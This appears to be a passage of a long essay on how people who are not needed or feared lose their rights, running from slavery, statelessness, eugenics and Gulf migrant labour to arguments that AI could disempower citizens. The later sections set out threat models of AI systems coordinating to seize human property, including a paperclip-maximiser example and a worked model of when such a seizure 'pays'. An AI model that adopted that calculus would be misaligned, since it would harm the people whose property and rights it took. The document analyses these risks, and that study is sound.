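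This was expropriation, the taking of property without consent or full payment, and the government carried it out entirely through laws and decrees. A homeowner's title protected her from burglars and rival claimants but gave her no immunity against the state that enforced it. In 1968, a quarter of a century after most of the deportees had died, West Germany's Constitutional Court held that the Eleventh Decree was so unjust that it had never been valid.

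Being economically useful gave Jews some protection, but not for long. Arms factories in Berlin relied on Jewish forced labourers, and the authorities postponed those workers' deportation until they could be replaced. In February 1943 the police arrested thousands of them, many at their machines. The Nazi leadership was willing to accept economic losses to act on its hatred, and being useful or owned does not remove that danger.

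### The right to have rights

Hannah Arendt, a German Jewish philosopher who fled Germany in 1933 and spent more than a decade stateless, argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that stateless people had lost something more basic than any of the rights usually listed. A prisoner has lost his liberty but still has a lawyer, a sentence and a release date, whereas a stateless refugee may walk about freely and yet have no government obliged to do anything for him.

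By Arendt's test, a person is living outside the law if committing a small burglary would improve his legal position, because a thief at least gets a trial. She said such a person lacks a "right to have rights", meaning a right to belong to a political community that will guarantee his other rights. In her view, human rights had failed the people they were supposed to protect, those with nothing left except their humanity. She remarked that a famous refugee had better chances than an unknown one, just as a dog with a name does better than a stray.

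By this standard the Cherokee still had rights in 1832, but no longer belonged to a community that would enforce them. A wife under coverture did belong to one, through her husband. Slaves are harder to classify. Arendt thought that even they had a position in human society, because other people needed and exploited their labour. In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson argued nearly the opposite, that slavery cut people off from any recognized ties to parents, children or community. Lydia's case supports Patterson. Her labour had a place in North Carolina's economy, but so did the labour of mules, so having such a place does not show that she belonged to human society.

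Stateless people have more protection now than when Arendt wrote. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, hears complaints from anyone within a member state's jurisdiction, citizen or not. But the court depends on governments to carry out its judgments, as Marshall did.

### Two escapes that ended in court

In 1769 Charles Stewart brought an enslaved man named James Somerset from Boston to London. Somerset escaped two years later. Stewart had him seized and chained on a ship bound for Jamaica, where the captain was to sell him. Three people who had been godparents at Somerset's baptism applied for habeas corpus. Granville Sharp, a government clerk who had taught himself law to fight slavery, helped organize the case, and Somerset's lawyers worked without a fee.

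Lord Mansfield, the Chief Justice, urged the two sides to settle. He said that freeing the 14,000 or 15,000 slaves thought to be in England might cost their owners more than £700,000. He feared what might follow, as did the judges who turned down Happy the elephant, but in June 1772 he ruled against the owner and freed Somerset. He held that slavery was so "odious" that only positive law could support it, and that no English law let a master ship a slave abroad by force.

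The ruling did not help slaves in the colonies, where positive law supported slavery. The US Supreme Court accepted the same principle in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), describing slavery as "a mere municipal regulation". But it also held that the Constitution gave owners a right to recover runaways, and that no state could limit this right.

Standing Bear, a chief of the Ponca people, used habeas corpus a century after Somerset. In 1877 the US government forced the Ponca to move from Nebraska to what is now Oklahoma, where many died, including Standing Bear's son. He had promised to bury the boy at home, and in January 1879 he set out north with about thirty others. General George Crook arrested them on orders from Washington. Crook disliked the orders and seems to have tipped off a newspaper editor, Thomas Tibbles, who publicized the case and found two lawyers willing to take it for free.

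The government's lawyer argued that an Indian was not a "person" who could use habeas corpus. In *Standing Bear v. Crook* (1879), Judge Elmer Dundy looked the word up in a dictionary, found that it covered any living human being, and ordered the Ponca released. Under the same reasoning, Tommy would have stayed in his cage. The ruling did not make Standing Bear a citizen. When his brother Big Snake also tried to leave the reservation in Oklahoma, soldiers arrested him and later shot and killed him.

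Both men left without permission, which gave their allies a case to argue. Standing Bear also addressed the court himself. According to Tibbles, he held out his hand and said that it was not the colour of the judge's but would bleed if pierced. Neither man is likely to have won without his allies, who supplied legal knowledge, publicity and access to a judge.

### Revolt, war and legislation

Far more people gained their freedom through force and legislation than through courts. In August 1791 slaves in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, burned the plantations and started a war. Two years later French officials there needed soldiers against Britain and Spain, so they offered freedom to slaves who would fight for France, and then to all slaves. The government in Paris abolished slavery throughout its colonies in 1794. Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to retake control and planned to restore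 slavery, but yellow fever weakened the army and the former slaves defeated it. They declared Haiti independent in 1804. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs, largely to compensate former property owners, in exchange for recognizing the new country.

Abolition in Britain depended more on allies, since Parliament had to pass the laws and slaves could not vote. About 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Slavery continued in the colonies for another generation. At Christmas 1831 Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon in Jamaica, led a strike that became a revolt of perhaps 60,000 people. The authorities killed hundreds, including Sharpe, but the revolt persuaded many people in Britain that keeping slavery would mean more bloodshed. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833.

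Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 freed some 800,000 people and gave their owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, as compensation for lost property. The freed people received nothing, and most had to go on working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838.

The United States ended slavery through a civil war that began in 1861 as a fight over the survival of the Union. That May, three enslaved men who had been building Confederate defences escaped to Fort Monroe in Virginia. When a Confederate officer asked for them back, the fort's commander, General Benjamin Butler, replied that if they were property he would keep them as "contraband of war", like any other enemy equipment. Hundreds of thousands more enslaved people fled to Union lines during the war. About 180,000 Black men, most of them former slaves, joined the Union army. The Thirteenth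 Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, and owners almost everywhere received no payment. In 1868 the Fourteenth Amendment overturned *Dred Scott* by granting citizenship to everyone born in the country and subject to its laws.

Much of what enslaved people did to help themselves worked because others needed their labour or military service. Jamaican planters could not harvest sugar during a strike, and French commanders in Saint-Domingue and Union generals in America were short of soldiers. The Cherokee had no comparable leverage over Georgia, which would not have gained from their labour and got what it wanted when they left.

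### Did Britain abolish slavery against its own interest?

If powerful people stop exploiting others only when it is no longer profitable, then a population that nobody needs cannot expect their conscience to protect it much. Historians have argued about whether Britain abolished slavery for this reason since Eric Williams published *Capitalism and Slavery* in 1944. Williams, later the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued that profits from slavery had helped to finance British industry, and that abolition came when slavery no longer suited the industrial economy. In his account, the West Indian colonies declined after American independence, while British manufacturers wanted cheap sugar and free trade and resented the tariffs that protected the planters. He thought the moral campaign against slavery succeeded because it suited these interests.

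The American historian Seymour Drescher attacked the economic part of this argument in *Econocide* (1977). Using British trade figures, he found that the slave colonies accounted for a larger share of Britain's trade just before 1807 than they had before the American Revolution. The revolt in Saint-Domingue had ruined their biggest competitor, and Britain had just acquired new territory in the Caribbean that planters wanted to fill with slaves. Drescher argued that Britain damaged a thriving business because huge numbers of ordinary people demanded abolition. Many of those who petitioned for it lived in industrial towns such as Manchester, which bought slave-grown cotton.

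Defenders of Williams reply that the trade figures hide the planters' difficulties. David Ryden argues that a glut of sugar drove down their profits just before 1807. Williams's case is also stronger for 1833, when the West Indies mattered much less to the British economy. But owners don't want to lose a business just because it is in temporary trouble, and the planters fought abolition to the end. Britain also kept paying after 1807. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that its campaign against the slave trade, including naval patrols and lost commerce, cost nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years.

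Drescher's argument about 1807 is the stronger one. Voters and petitioners can impose real losses on an industry for the sake of people who have no vote. It helped that most Britons owned no slaves, that the country had other ways to get rich, and that taxpayers eventually compensated the owners. Californians voted for larger pig pens under similar conditions. Mississippi, by contrast, depended on slavery for most of its income in 1860 and went to war to keep it.

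### Slavery and animal farming

Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, wrote in his *Narrative* (1845) that after his master died, the valuers who came to divide the estate lined up men, women and children with the horses, sheep and pigs and examined them all in the same way. Livestock law today defers to common practice and relies on owners' self-interest, as the law of slavery did.

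Many people are offended when animal rights campaigners compare the treatment of animals to slavery or the Holocaust. Defenders of slavery claimed that Africans were close to beasts, so showing a slave beside a cow can repeat the insult, even unintentionally. In 2005 PETA, an American animal rights group, suspended a touring exhibition of such images after the NAACP, a civil rights organization, protested. German courts stopped PETA from running posters that paired concentration camp prisoners with caged hens, and in 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found that the ban did not violate free speech.

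The victims' suffering also differs. An enslaved mother might live for years in fear that her owner would sell her children, and she knew that the people around her considered her less than human. A sow may be distressed when a farmer removes her piglets, but she does not spend the previous year dreading it or understand it as contempt. Marjorie Spiegel defended the comparison in *The Dreaded Comparison* (1988), arguing that likening two systems of domination does not equate their victims. Douglass told Black farmers in an 1873 speech that slavery had also encouraged cruelty to horses, oxen and mules.

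The legal comparison between slaves and animals is sound for the powers of owners, but not for the remedy. Slavery depended on false beliefs about enslaved people, and when legislatures abandoned those beliefs, they could give freed slaves an existing legal status that suited them. A pig, by contrast, does lack many human abilities, and most of a citizen's rights would be no use to it. Courts have been unwilling to extend the law of slavery to animals. In 2012 a federal judge dismissed PETA's claim that SeaWorld was holding five orcas in violation of the Thirteenth Amendment, ruling that the amendment protects only human beings.

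Animals also have to rely on human allies. They can escape, but they cannot explain to a judge why they did, organize a strike or enlist in an army that will free them in return. Freed slaves wanted land, wages, schools and the vote, and knew what to do with them, whereas a broiler chicken that left its shed would still need somebody to feed it and might not be able to walk far.

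## Do people keep their rights when nobody needs their work?

Enslaved Jamaicans could stop the sugar harvest, and Black soldiers could help the Union win the Civil War. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary citizens have similar leverage over their governments and may lose it if AI can replace them.

### What governments get from their citizens

States have long relied on their citizens for work, taxes and military service. According to Kulveit and colleagues, governments' need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments also need most people to obey the law and pay taxes without constant coercion. Elections give citizens visible control over the state, but Kulveit and colleagues think the state's dependence on its citizens may matter even more.

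Suppose AI systems did most of the work, and taxes on the profits paid for most public spending. A government would then lose little revenue by neglecting its schools, and would risk less by restricting civil liberties. Citizens might keep the vote, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. The government could support people who had lost their wages, but this would give it economic leverage over them, because they would depend on its payments and it would no longer depend on their taxes.

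David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, put the argument more bluntly in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He expects that many people living on state payments would become something like full-time activists, since lobbying for a bigger payment would be their only way to get ahead. Governments would find this destabilizing and look for ways to reduce citizens' influence. His main hope is that people will have AI advisers that warn them in time, though he doubts that governments would let everyone use an AI that would organize against the government.

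Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, also argues that modern democracy rests on unusual conditions that may not last. Such arguments claim both that people gained political rights because rulers needed or feared them, and that people would lose those rights if rulers no longer did. There is plenty of historical evidence about the first claim and much less about the second.

### Why did elites share the vote?

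In nineteenth-century Europe, wealthy elites gave the vote to poorer men who were likely to use it to tax the wealthy. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elites did this because they feared revolution. When the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced his reform bill in 1831, he said that its aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution" and that nobody opposed universal suffrage more firmly than he did.

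The rich could have offered the poor money instead of votes, but they could also have stopped paying once the danger passed. Acemoglu and Robinson's model shows when this matters. In most years the poor are too disorganized to revolt, but in any year there is a probability *q* that they could succeed. Let *y* be a poor man's yearly income, *T* the largest yearly transfer he could get from the rich, and *β* the weight he gives to next year compared with this one. If the poor get the vote, they will set taxes to collect *T* every year, so democracy is worth this much to him:

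(*y* + *T*) / (1 − *β*)

If the rich keep power and pay only when a revolt is possible, he gets *T* this year but expects it only with probability *q* in each later year:

*y* / (1 − *β*) + *T* + *βqT* / (1 − *β*)

Suppose *y* is 10, *T* is 2, *β* is 0.9, and a revolution would be worth 110 to him. Democracy is worth 120, so he would accept it. If *q* is 0.1, temporary payments are worth only 103.8, and he will revolt unless he gets the vote. If *q* is 0.6, the payments are worth 112.8, so the rich can keep power by paying him. A well-organized working class may therefore be less likely to win the vote, because a constant threat makes the promise of future payments believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state before real parliamentary government.

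If AI made revolt hopeless, *q* would fall to zero and the rich would not need to offer votes or money. People who already had the vote would keep it in this model, but only because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take it away. Governments have taken it away before. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and only 1,342 in 1904, after a new state constitution imposed literacy and property tests. Black workers there lost the vote even though planters still needed their labor.

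### How strong is the evidence for fear?

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested the theory on Grey's reform. Farm labourers rioted across the English countryside between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the 1831 election was in effect a referendum on the reform bill. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted the number within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby swung further towards pro-reform candidates.

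Riots might have broken out mainly in places that were already turning towards reform. To account for this, Aidt and Franck estimated each constituency's exposure from its travel time to Sevenoaks, because the riots began there and spread along the roads from Kent. In their simplest estimates, the riots account for about half of the national swing, while the effect in the estimates based on travel time is large enough to explain all of it. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, reanalysed the study and concluded that the larger estimates came from ignoring how the riots' effects varied between places. He found no good evidence that the riots were decisive or that fear of revolution moved voters.

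Comparisons across countries support the theory better. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, studied Europe from 1820 to 1938, using revolutions abroad to measure how worried each country's elite was likely to be about revolution at home. One additional revolutionary event raised the odds of a suffrage reform in neighbouring countries by 75%, and the share of men who could vote there by about two percentage points. *Conquered or Granted?*, a worldwide study by the political scientist Adam Przeworski, also found that elites extended the vote to poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats.

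Elites may also have gained from sharing the vote. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, point out that when few people can vote, politicians win elections by giving jobs and favours to the voters whose support is in doubt. Everyone else in the elite pays for this and gets little back. As the electorate grows, personal favours win over a smaller share of voters, so politicians compete by offering benefits for everyone, such as clean water. In the 1830s life expectancy in Britain's large provincial cities was 29 years, and cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones. A majority of the elite could therefore have preferred a wider vote even with no threat of revolt.

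British public spending fits this account fairly well. Local governments' share of all government spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, water and roads. Spending on the poor fell from 2% of national income in 1820 to under 1% for most of the rest of the century, which is odd if the rich had extended the vote to promise money to the poor. Lizzeri and Persico see their theory as complementary to explanations based on the threat of revolution. Their theory is slightly more encouraging for people who cannot revolt or strike, because Victorian elites had reasons to care about their neighbours' health that had nothing to do with their neighbours' work. But elites had those reasons because they lived in the same cities as their neighbours and caught the same diseases, which AI systems would not do.

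Women won the vote in Britain without posing a serious threat of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson credit changing values, and add that votes for women did not threaten to move much money from rich to poor. Przeworski thinks politicians hoped to win women's votes. If values were the main reason, powerful people will sometimes share power with people they do not fear, at least when they lose little by it.

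### Votes for soldiers

The dependence argument is easier to test with armies, because governments' need for soldiers has risen and fallen. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage used data on thirteen great powers since 1600 to show that railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that precise long-range weapons made them less attractive in the late twentieth. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) suggests that the need for soldiers could affect voting because conscripts are effective only if they are willing to fight, so rulers have to offer them something.

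*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) covers countries where some men still lacked the vote, from the early nineteenth century onwards. The probability that such a country would extend the vote to more men in a given year was about 1.5% if it had no conscription, 2.3% if it had conscription but was at peace, and 11.9% if it had conscription and was at war. The timing suggests that governments traded the vote for military service. The study did not find that conscription also led to other democratic reforms, as it should have, especially just after wars, if governments had mainly feared armed men coming home. However, the study rests on only 47 extensions of the vote.

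War often damages democracy too. In *War and Democratic Backsliding*, Benmelech and Monteiro find that outbreaks of conflict since 1948 have caused large and lasting declines in democracy. The declines occur mainly in civil wars, in divided societies and in countries fighting for the first time.

People have so far kept the vote as mass armies have declined. *Explaining the worldwide decline in the length of mandatory military service, 1970–2010* documents how compulsory service has become much rarer and shorter since 1970. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, largely because it was sending men of that age to Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. This counts against the idea that people lose a right as soon as the reason for granting it is gone. But young Americans still worked and paid taxes, so the government had other reasons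 to keep them content.

### Governments that live on oil

A rentier state lives mainly on income from assets such as oil, so it has less need to tax its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as a model for a government funded by AI. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that the ones relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even outside the Middle East. He attributed this to governments using oil money to tax people lightly, buy support and pay for security forces. He also thought that oil-rich countries can grow wealthy without moving people into the kinds of jobs that help them organize.

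Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that countries with and without oil differ in many other ways. A country with weak institutions might be autocratic and also fail to develop any other industry, which would make oil look like the cause of its autocracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they instead followed individual countries over time, some from 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals rose. They found no such general tendency, and in some tests democracy increased. Venezuela, for example, was already a major oil exporter when its dictatorship fell in 1958, and it then held competitive elections for four decades.

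In a 2014 reply, Jørgen Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's own data and found that oil made dictatorships less likely to become democratic after many governments nationalized the industry in the 1970s, but not before. Until then, foreign companies had taken much of the profit. This fits the dependence argument, since oil can free a government from depending on its citizens only if the government gets the money.

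Oil seems to help dictators stay in power, but there is little evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway discovered a large oil field in 1969 and is still among the most democratic countries in the world. But it taxes its people heavily and needs their work, so it has never been as independent of them as a government funded by AI might be.

### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

Qatar hardly needs its citizens' work. They make up roughly a tenth of its about three million residents, and foreigners hold around 95% of the jobs. Citizens still get free schooling and health care and pay no personal income tax, and most of those who work have secure jobs with the state. Other Gulf governments have also looked after their citizens, so Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, are wrong to cite Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries that leave most of their citizens in abject poverty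 because they live on oil.

Rulers are this generous partly because they fear revolt. When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Acemoglu and Robinson's model describes this kind of response, in which rulers pay people off during a dangerous period and keep power for themselves. Family ties are another reason. Qatar, for example, has only a few hundred thousand citizens, and many of them are related to someone in government.

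Citizens of Qatar and Kuwait have weak political rights. Qatar held its first election for a national legislature in 2021, then abolished such elections after a referendum in 2024. In May 2024 the emir of Kuwait suspended the country's elected parliament for up to four years. His government then began revoking people's citizenship. By May 2025 the news agency AFP had counted more than 37,000 people who had lost it, most of them women who had become citizens through marriage. One woman found out when her bank card stopped working. The government promised that these women would keep their social benefits, but they lost their political rights. In Hohfeld's terms, they had claims against the state but no immunity, meaning no protection against the state changing their legal status.

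Qatar could not function without migrant workers, yet they cannot vote or form trade unions, and the government can deport them. Under the sponsorship system used across the Gulf, a worker's right to live in the country depends on an employer. Until 2020, a worker in Qatar also needed the employer's permission to change jobs.

Qatar needs migrants as a group but can easily replace any one of them with a new recruit from Nepal or Bangladesh. A builder who refuses to work in the afternoon heat loses his job and perhaps his visa, while his employer loses a few days' work. Migrants usually earn more than they could at home, because otherwise they would not come. But they have fewer rights than citizens, even though Qatar needs their work more, so usefulness alone does not bring rights.

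### People whom others support

Rich countries also support millions of people who do little or no paid work, including some who will never be useful to an employer. Timothy W., a boy from Rochester, New Hampshire, was missing much of his brain and could not walk or speak. His school district refused to teach him because it thought he could not benefit. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled that American law guarantees an education to every disabled child, however severe the disability. Parents of disabled children had campaigned and sued for years to get this law.

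Children without disabilities will one day work and pay taxes, so a government has a reason to invest in them, but most parents would protect them anyway. Children still do worse than pensioners in politics. In 2021 the US Congress temporarily increased payments to families, and child poverty fell to 5.2% on the Supplemental Poverty Measure. Congress let the increase expire, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022.

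Pensioners can defend their interests by voting. In the 2020 presidential election, 76% of American citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. Younger voters have their own reasons to support pensions, since they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Voters have no similar personal interest in protecting broiler chickens.

Adults under guardianship depend more on other people's honesty. By an often-quoted estimate, there are 1.3 million of them in the United States. In 2013 April Parks, a professional guardian in Las Vegas, obtained a court order making her the guardian of a retired couple, Rudy and Rennie North, who did not know about the hearing. She moved them out of their home and took control of their money. They owned property and had all the rights of citizens, but Parks exercised many of those rights for them. Their daughter fought to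 end the guardianship, and Parks later went to prison for exploiting her wards.

People with power protect dependent people because they have dependent relatives and may become dependent themselves in old age. In an AI economy, nearly everyone might depend on support, so dependent people would be a majority of voters. But if a few people owned the AI systems and controlled the government, they would not be related to most of the population and would not expect to need public support themselves.

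### When officials counted the cost

In 1924 Virginia passed a law allowing state institutions to sterilize people they considered "feeble-minded". The first person chosen was Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old who had become pregnant and said she had been raped. Her foster parents had then sent her to the institution where her mother already lived. A nurse who had looked at Buck's baby for the trial testified that the child seemed "not quite normal".

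Buck had a lawyer, a trial and an appeal to the Supreme Court, which approved her sterilization by eight votes to one in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the country sometimes asks its best citizens to die for it, so it could ask a smaller sacrifice of those who "already sap the strength of the State". The historian Paul Lombardo later showed that her lawyer was a friend of the law's supporters and made almost no effort to win. Buck had worked for her foster family and supported herself after her release, so she was not a burden. Her daughter made the honour roll at school before dying at eight.

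American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under laws like Virginia's, and elected legislatures had passed most of those laws. States have since repealed them, but the Supreme Court has never formally overruled Buck v. Bell. Buck could not protect herself by voting because she was too young when Virginia chose her for sterilization, and her closest relatives were in no position to help.

From 1939 a secret German programme, later known as T4 after its address in Berlin, collected forms on patients in psychiatric hospitals and care homes that asked what work each patient did. Doctors in Berlin used the forms to decide who should die, usually without seeing the patient. By August 1941, staff at six centres had gassed about 70,000 people. Historians including Maike Rotzoll and Gerrit Hohendorf studied some 3,000 of the victims' files and found that the ability to do useful work was the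 most important factor in whether a patient survived.

The historian Götz Aly found that patients whose families visited and asked questions were more likely to survive, but many families did not ask. In August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, preached against the killings and warned his listeners that they too would be in danger when they grew old and unproductive, as would soldiers who came home disabled. Hitler stopped the gassing programme three weeks later, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. In total, probably between 200,000 and 300,000 people were killed across German-controlled Europe.

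The killings were never legal, even under Nazi law. Lothar Kreyssig, a judge responsible for people under guardianship in Brandenburg, noticed that his wards were dying and filed a murder complaint against one of the programme's leaders. The justice minister showed him a letter from Hitler authorizing the killings, and Kreyssig soon lost his job.

Both cases show how badly a government can treat a minority it considers useless, but they happened in countries that still needed most people's work. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if nearly everyone became useless at once. A government would find it harder to separate such a large group from everyone else, and bishops would have more listeners who felt threatened.

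### What happened to the horses

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at more than 26 million around the First World War and fell to about three million by 1960. A farmer keeps a workhorse only if its work is worth more than its food and stable, and tractors steadily lowered the value of that work. The economic historian Gregory Clark points out that horses could always have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed. Growing the feed had also taken up more than a fifth of the country's harvested cropland in the early twentieth century, and farmers could now use that land for something else.

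Economists often argue that people will always find work because they can specialize in whatever they do least badly compared with machines. Duvenaud accepts this argument in principle, but thinks humans may become too slow and unreliable to be worth hiring even at very low wages. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that machines might one day do the same work for less than it costs to feed a person. People with no other income would then be in the same position as the horses.

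Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee answered this comparison in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). Unlike horses, humans can own capital, so they could live on income from the machines that replaced them. They can also vote for governments that share this income. Brynjolfsson and McAfee acknowledged that capital ownership is very unequal, which makes the vote more important for most people. Their argument assumes that voters would still control the state, an assumption that Kulveit and colleagues question.

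Another difference is that horses disappeared mainly because their owners stopped breeding them, though many were slaughtered for pet food. Employers do not decide how many children people have. A collapse in demand for human work would reduce people's incomes long before it affected their numbers.

The United States now has between six and seven million horses, most of them kept for riding, sport or company. Their owners like them and will pay to keep them. The country's last horse slaughterhouses closed in 2007 after campaigns by people who objected to killing horses for meat. There are fewer horses than when farms depended on them, but many probably live better.

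Demand for chickens, by contrast, has risen. American farms raised about 1.8 billion chickens for meat in 1960 and now raise about five times as many, yet many states weakened the birds' legal protection over the same decades. Rising demand has not improved their treatment, because companies can get everything they want from a chicken without its agreement.

Being useful gets a worker better treatment when he can refuse to work and his employer cannot easily do without him. It gets him much less if he cannot refuse. The German patients who could work often lived longer because of it, but they had no say in what work they did or how the staff treated them.

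### Human work in 2026

Most people can still withhold work that somebody wants. Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax the use of AI before those governments lose their incentive to look after citizens, but accept that nobody yet knows whether AI will cause mass unemployment.

Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, while experienced workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. Employers can more easily do without new graduates because they have not learned what experienced colleagues know. Graduates who have not been hired have no work to withhold, so they cannot threaten a costly strike the way a union of experienced programmers still could.

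## Would human ownership last in an economy run by AI?

Young graduates who have no work to withhold may still own shares or a house. Brynjolfsson and McAfee hoped that such property would spare humans the fate of the workhorses. Whether it would depends on how much people own to begin with and whether they would keep it once AI systems did nearly all the work.

### AI systems as property

The law currently treats an AI system as a thing. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the American law professor Peter Salib and his co-author Goldstein describe such systems as the property of the companies that create them. People own those companies, directly or through pension funds. Salib gave an example to the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*. If a future OpenAI model built up savings in a cryptocurrency wallet, the coins would already belong to OpenAI, which could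 take them at any time. Similarly, the savings that Roman slaves managed belonged to their masters, who could take them at any time.

Some American states have tried to make this permanent. In 2022 Idaho passed a law denying personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, objects and the natural environment. Utah passed a similar law in 2024 that also covers plants, weather and astronomical objects. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or managing companies. There may be ways around such laws. Shawn Bayern, another American law professor, has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, give a computer program control of it by contract and then resign as its last member, leaving the program in charge of whatever the company owned.

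Pope Leo XIV opposed AI personhood in a speech to scientists on 30 October 2026. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, he called machines "tools, not persons". He warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could hide human responsibility, "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity". If an AI system misdiagnosed a patient, for example, the patient would rather sue the hospital than a program that has no money.

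As long as AI systems are property, their earnings go to human owners. But legal ownership is useful only if others respect it, and AI systems might one day be able to ignore it.

### Retiring among robots

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should care more about sharing laws with robots than about giving robots the right values. People who had to move to another country, he suggested, would look for one where they could prosper and where the law protected them from theft. They would worry much less about how its inhabitants answered surveys on values. A retiree would not even need the locals to want her skills. Hanson thought humans would be like this retiree once robots far surpassed them. If the robots kept the peace with humans under the same laws they used among themselves, people's savings could buy them a comfortable life at the edge of a very rich society.

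Hanson's argument depends mostly on that condition, since robots might have one law for themselves and another for humans. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, tried to explain why robots would keep a common law with humans. Without any law, the strongest coalition robs everyone else, and then the strongest part of that coalition can rob the rest of it. A large group can avoid this by having a law that commits its members to side with the victim in any smaller conflict. Anyone who wants to break the commitment has to recruit a majority, measured by power, before somebody reports the plot. Even a successful plotter ends up in a smaller group that has just shown it is willing to rob its weakest members.

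Neither of these deterrents requires kindness, so both could work among robots. Grace cautioned, though, that people may refrain from robbing all the left-handed or all the elderly because they like them, and robots might not like humans. She also thought a few very powerful robots would be more dangerous than many, because they could organize a takeover more easily.

Grace worried most about a clear line between humans and robots. Such a line could let each robot guess which side the others would take, so they would not need to recruit each other secretly. Robots would also have less reason to fear the same treatment later if no equally obvious line divided them from one another. She therefore wanted many kinds of robots, mixtures of robot and human, and no separate laws for the two groups. On this reasoning, the statutes in Idaho and Utah are risky because they write that line into law.

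### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, makes a similar argument. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He asks why the other 49 American states do not seize the property of Alaskans, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the Constitution to make this legal, and would win a war if Alaska resisted. Some Americans would object because they care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the states hold back mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next. People would stop working and investing if they expected to lose the proceeds.

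An AI system could follow the same reasoning without caring about humans at all. Assadi uses the standard example of an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It could try to seize the world's steel in a revolution, but it would be left with nothing if the revolution failed. It might expect to end up with more paperclips by getting a job, investing its wages and buying paperclips with the money.

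His historical evidence is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation and took grain from peasants. Industrial output fell by 80%, he told Filan in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (February 2026), and Lenin soon retreated. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were taking property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories. The collapse is weak evidence of what would happen if a government took property only from people who produced nothing.

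Henry VIII's England is a closer match. Between 1536 and 1540 the king closed the monasteries and took their land, which made up a large share of the country's farmland. His officials accused the monks of idleness and vice. The Crown later took the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead, so other religious bodies had been right to fear they were next. But lay landowners bought much of the land and kept investing. The economists Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer found in 2021 that parishes with former monastic land later had more innovation in farming and more industry. Investors can evidently tell a seizure with clear limits from an attack on property in general.

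### When would seizure pay?

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much protection the fear of being next could give. Suppose AIs hold 90 units of wealth and humans hold 10. The AIs consider taking the 10 and dividing it in proportion to what each of them already has. Let *p* be the added risk that, having set this precedent, they later lose everything to other AIs. If they leave the humans alone, they keep 90. If they take the 10, they can expect

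100 × (1 − *p*)

which is more than 90 only if *p* is less than 10%. The threshold is always equal to the human share of wealth.

Now suppose there are many kinds of AI, some partly owned by humans or merged with them. A seizure of human property might then leave each AI unsure whether its own kind would be safe next time, adding a 15% risk. If humans and AIs are clearly separate and everyone expects the seizure to stop at humans, the added risk might be only 2%.

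| Human share of wealth | Seizure pays if added risk is below | Blurred line (15% risk) | Clean line (2% risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Pays | Pays |
| 10% | 10% | Does not pay | Pays |
| 1% | 1% | Does not pay | Does not pay |

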